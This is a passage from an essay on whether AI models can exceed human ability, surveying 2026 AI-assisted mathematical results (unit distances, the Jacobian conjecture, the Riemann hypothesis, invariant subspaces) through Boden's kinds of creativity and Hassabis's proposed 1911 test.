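The gap also does not show that human judgement has reached its limit, since the reviewers easily saw that the papers were poor. The AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance either, and they pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The scarce resource was expert time. Each paper took experts days to review, while a program can check a mathematical answer in a fraction of a second. Reinforcement learning needs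 many thousands of judgements, so on tasks like these the time experts need to rate work may hold models back long before the experts' ability does.

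## Discoveries that were in no training data

Expert time is less of a bottleneck in mathematics because a program can check a formal proof. AI systems also made their clearest discoveries in 2026 in this field. Whether these discoveries are evidence that models can exceed human ability depends on who they were new to and in what way they were new.

### Kinds of novelty

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A child who works out Pythagoras's theorem alone has been creative but has added nothing to human knowledge. A model's answer can also fall between the two, new to all the people who produced its training data but already known to someone else.

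Boden also described three kinds of creativity:

- **Combinational** creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way.
- **Exploratory** creativity finds new possibilities within accepted rules, such as the corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero found in Go.
- **Transformational** creativity changes the rules, so that people can think things that made no sense before. Einstein did this by giving up absolute time.

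A discovery can be new to all humanity without being transformational. Such a discovery would refute Silver's claim of a ceiling but not Misra and Zahavy's, which is about new premises rather than new theorems.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, most mathematicians had believed that square grids were essentially the best arrangement. An internal OpenAI model disproved this belief in May 2026.

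Grids do well because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. If the grid lines are a fifth of a unit apart, each point far from the edge has 12 neighbours exactly one unit away. Four lie along the lines, and the other eight exist because 3² + 4² = 5². With a spacing of 1/√325 there are 24, because 325 is 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15². Finer grids give still more, but the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs one unit apart stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough, which would mean no arrangement does much better than a grid. The model found arrangements with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs for arbitrarily large n, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

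To see how, treat each point as a complex number a + bi. Two points are one unit apart if their difference has length 1, and such differences come from factorising primes. Since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), the fraction

(2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5

has length 1. The primes 13, 17 and many others factorise in the same way. For each one we can choose which factor goes on top of the fraction, so k primes give 2^k differences of length 1. But each new prime is larger than the last, and larger primes require a finer grid with far more points.

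The new construction keeps the primes small and enlarges the number system instead. In a suitable system of degree 2d, a single small prime splits into d pairs of factors, which gives 2^d choices. Some choices don't correspond to a number in the system, but with enough small primes, plenty do. The number of points grows only like C^d for some constant C, so the number of neighbours is a fixed power of the number of points. Each point has d complex coordinates, and the construction keeps one of them to place the point in the plane. The chosen differences have length 1 in every coordinate, so points that differ by one of them are still one unit apart in the plane.

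This works only if there are number systems of higher and higher degree whose points do not become too sparse. In the 1960s, Golod and Shafarevich found the main idea needed to build them. Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians checked and simplified the proof. They write that it relies crucially on ideas that can be traced, at least in retrospect, to Golod and Shafarevich, to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. The model applied these ideas, all from algebraic number theory, to a question about dots on a plane. In Boden's terms, the proof is combinational and new to everyone.

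People mainly checked, explained and extended the result. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI published a rewritten summary of the model's reasoning instead of its original output, so outsiders can't see how the model found the idea. Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin and colleagues then used similar techniques to settle another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture.

### A map that cannot be reversed

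The 1939 Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero constant everywhere, no two points, however far apart, end up in the same place, and another polynomial map reverses the first.

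On July 20, 2026, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a counterexample with three variables, in a social media post that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes in its title. The announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map, according to Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives the map along with code that verifies it. In one form, it sends (x, y, z) to (u, v, w), where

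u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant simplifies to the constant −2, yet the map can't be reversed, because it sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, for example, 1 + xy is −1/2, so u is −13/16 + 9/16, or −1/4, and v and w are both 0.

Ramos and colleagues confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle, and others did so with Lean. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. Three polynomials of degree up to 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients in total. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to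 try.

The discovery is exploratory, since the map was already possible within the centuries-old mathematics of polynomials and determinants. The result extends to any larger number of variables, because we can add variables that the map leaves unchanged, but it does not settle the two-variable case.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function encodes the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have a real part of exactly 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

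AI systems had already made progress on the problem in 2026. In August, Claude produced a partial result about the zeros. Anthropic says this was an unintended by-product of asking for a proof of the hypothesis itself, and that it extended earlier mathematicians' ideas. In October, OpenAI released a proof that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a narrowing sliver at the edge of the region where zeros could lie, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

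Alpöge released the full proof on November 20. Alpöge has described guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, so the credit belongs to both. There was no conventional paper, only a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day:

1. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
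2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers accepted every step. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

These checks show that the proof is correct, but not which of its ideas are new. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is an unfinished 265-page guide for human readers. It derives the hypothesis from an inequality about a weighted sum over powers of primes, then reduces that inequality to 13 statements that it does not prove. It also lists the published results that the Lean code uses. Until mathematicians have worked through the rest of the proof, nobody can say with confidence whether it mostly combines known methods or introduces new ones.

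### The invariant subspace problem

A linear operator is a transformation of space that preserves addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant if the operator maps it into itself. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every operator has at least one invariant line, which mathematicians can use to break the operator into simpler parts. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the kind of space used in quantum physics, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space.

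The invariant subspace problem has a long record of partial results and mistakes, as the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) recounts in *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*. Mathematicians proved in 1954 that the answer is yes for one important class of operators, and Victor Lomonosov extended this in 1973. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that the answer is no in Banach spaces, which are more general than Hilbert spaces. Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof in 2013 that the answer is yes for Hilbert spaces, but withdrew it after others found a gap. Enflo made the same claim in 2023.

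The answer is no. In December 2026 Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such invariant subspace. An internal research model had found the argument on November 14, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and helped improve the writing. The construction takes the limit of operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, where each operator becomes zero when applied enough times. The proof assumes that the limit has such a subspace and derives a contradiction.

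While working on the problem, Claude read a construction from OpenAI's October solution to an easier version. OpenAI's operator keeps its finite blocks apart, while Claude's links copies of the same block through small disturbances. The nearest source of Claude's idea was therefore another AI system's work rather than a person's.

*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the Lean proof, which three proof checkers accepted. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces and that the proof fails, as it should, without the condition that the subspace is closed.

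### How typical these cases are

Three of these four results disprove a conjecture or a hoped-for theorem by constructing an example, but larger counts do not support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released in October.

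Of the 100 most-discussed problems in djbinder's ranking, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

Most attempts still fail. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of them. OpenAI counted 63% of those as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with complete Lean proofs. Among the proofs without complete Lean versions, three had to be withdrawn within days and 14 needed repairs. Even with a low success rate, one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that models trained on human data cannot exceed human ability.

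### Is it only recombination?

Many mathematicians who accept these results say they only combine known methods. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, says of the unit distance proof that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". The article adds that the tools were not new, although applying them to this problem apparently was. Several of the experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof that Erdős was right would have been mathematically richer, because such proofs usually need new insights.

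If recombination is defined broadly, no proof could count against the objection, whether a person or a model wrote it.

A stricter version would count a proof as recombination only if all its main methods were already in the literature. The unit distance proof probably meets this description, but so do many celebrated human proofs. The short proof of Lomonosov's 1973 theorem, which surprised specialists, rests on a fixed-point theorem from 1930. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recalls the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of Sauer's own tricks is to replace a geometric space with an object from another field, ergodic theory. Sauer was stunned to find this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that had almost nothing else in common, and called the solutions "deeply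 creative".

Most of the difficulty is in choosing what to combine. With 10,000 known techniques, there are about 50 million possible pairs and 167 billion sets of three, almost all of them useless for any given problem. The ingredients of the unit distance proof had been in print for years, but the specialists who knew the problem had not put them together. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians who checked the proof, told Scientific American that AI systems can try all the known methods and keep going "for longer and in more treacherous waters" than people can.

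Under the most demanding version of the objection, a model must produce a new concept or method that mathematicians then use on other problems. Few human proofs meet this standard, though the best-remembered ones do. It is too early to say whether any AI proof will, since mathematicians can take decades to find out how useful an idea is, but the techniques of the unit distance proof have already settled a second problem. Leech and colleagues also describe a model's October proof about whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because they could not find a suitable way to define the whole numbers within the fractions, and the model's proof does not need one. However, Leech and colleagues rate the originality of the result about zeros above 7/8 much lower than its importance. The paper on that result introduces a new method but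 describes its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

### What the cases refute

The results of 2026 refute the claim that a model that starts from human data can never go beyond what humans know. Even if the proofs only recombine known ideas, nobody had these results before. Human help doesn't account for all of them either. Alpöge's guidance makes the Riemann proof a joint achievement, but for the invariant subspaces, the model found the argument and the people involved mainly confirmed and rewrote it.

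These discoveries leave open whether imitation alone can take a model past human ability, because developers had also trained these systems with rewards and let them work on a problem for a long time and look things up. No one has published a test of how their base models would have done on the same problems.

The proofs do, however, make it hard for a defender of the ceiling argument to claim both that imitation caps a model at human ability and that later training adds no new ability, though they could still claim either one. If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, then the base models could already produce steps towards proofs that no human had found, so training on human text had not capped them at human ability. If reinforcement learning added the ability instead, then premise 4 is false.

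### The 1911 test

Every theorem above answers a question that people had already asked, in terms they had already defined. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. Researchers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This turns Misra's thought experiment about physics before 1915 into an experiment they could run.

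The model would have a good deal to work with. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and its description as a geometry of space and time. Einstein had already argued that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally, and mathematicians had developed the calculus of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. Nobody yet had the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, or the equations that describe it. Finding these was transformational in Boden's sense, but much of the work was combining what others had published.

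Researchers have begun to train language models only on text from before a chosen date. A group based in Zurich trained Ranke-4B, which has 4 billion weights, from scratch on 80 billion tokens of historical text, and the data for one version stops at 1913. The group built it so that historians could question a model whose training data doesn't include how events turned out. The 1913 version has not come close to deriving general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion weights, on English text from before 1931. They tested it on programming in Python, which was released in 1991. With a few example programs in its prompt, talkie solved some very simple tasks, mostly by making small changes to the examples, but it solved far fewer than a similar model trained on modern text. This is modest evidence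 that a model can learn to use ideas newer than its training data, although people supplied those ideas in the prompt.

Such failures are hard to interpret because a model that fails may have been trained on too little text to reason well about anything. Ranke-4B's training text is less than 3% of the size of the Dolma collection, and today's leading models train on far more text than survives from before 1911.

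A success would also need careful checking. A modern preface or a misdated book could leak the answer into the training data. The researchers know the theory and might also give it away through their questions or the answers they reward. If a model produced thousands of theories and a physicist picked out the right one, much of the discovery would be the physicist's. The figure for Mercury is a partial safeguard, because a program can check whether a theory predicts 43 seconds of arc without anyone judging how plausible it sounds. Open mathematical problems avoid these leaks altogether because nobody knows the answer.

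Failing the test, even under fair conditions, would not show that a model is below human ability, because nearly all of the thousands of physicists with access to the same literature in 1911 would have failed it too.
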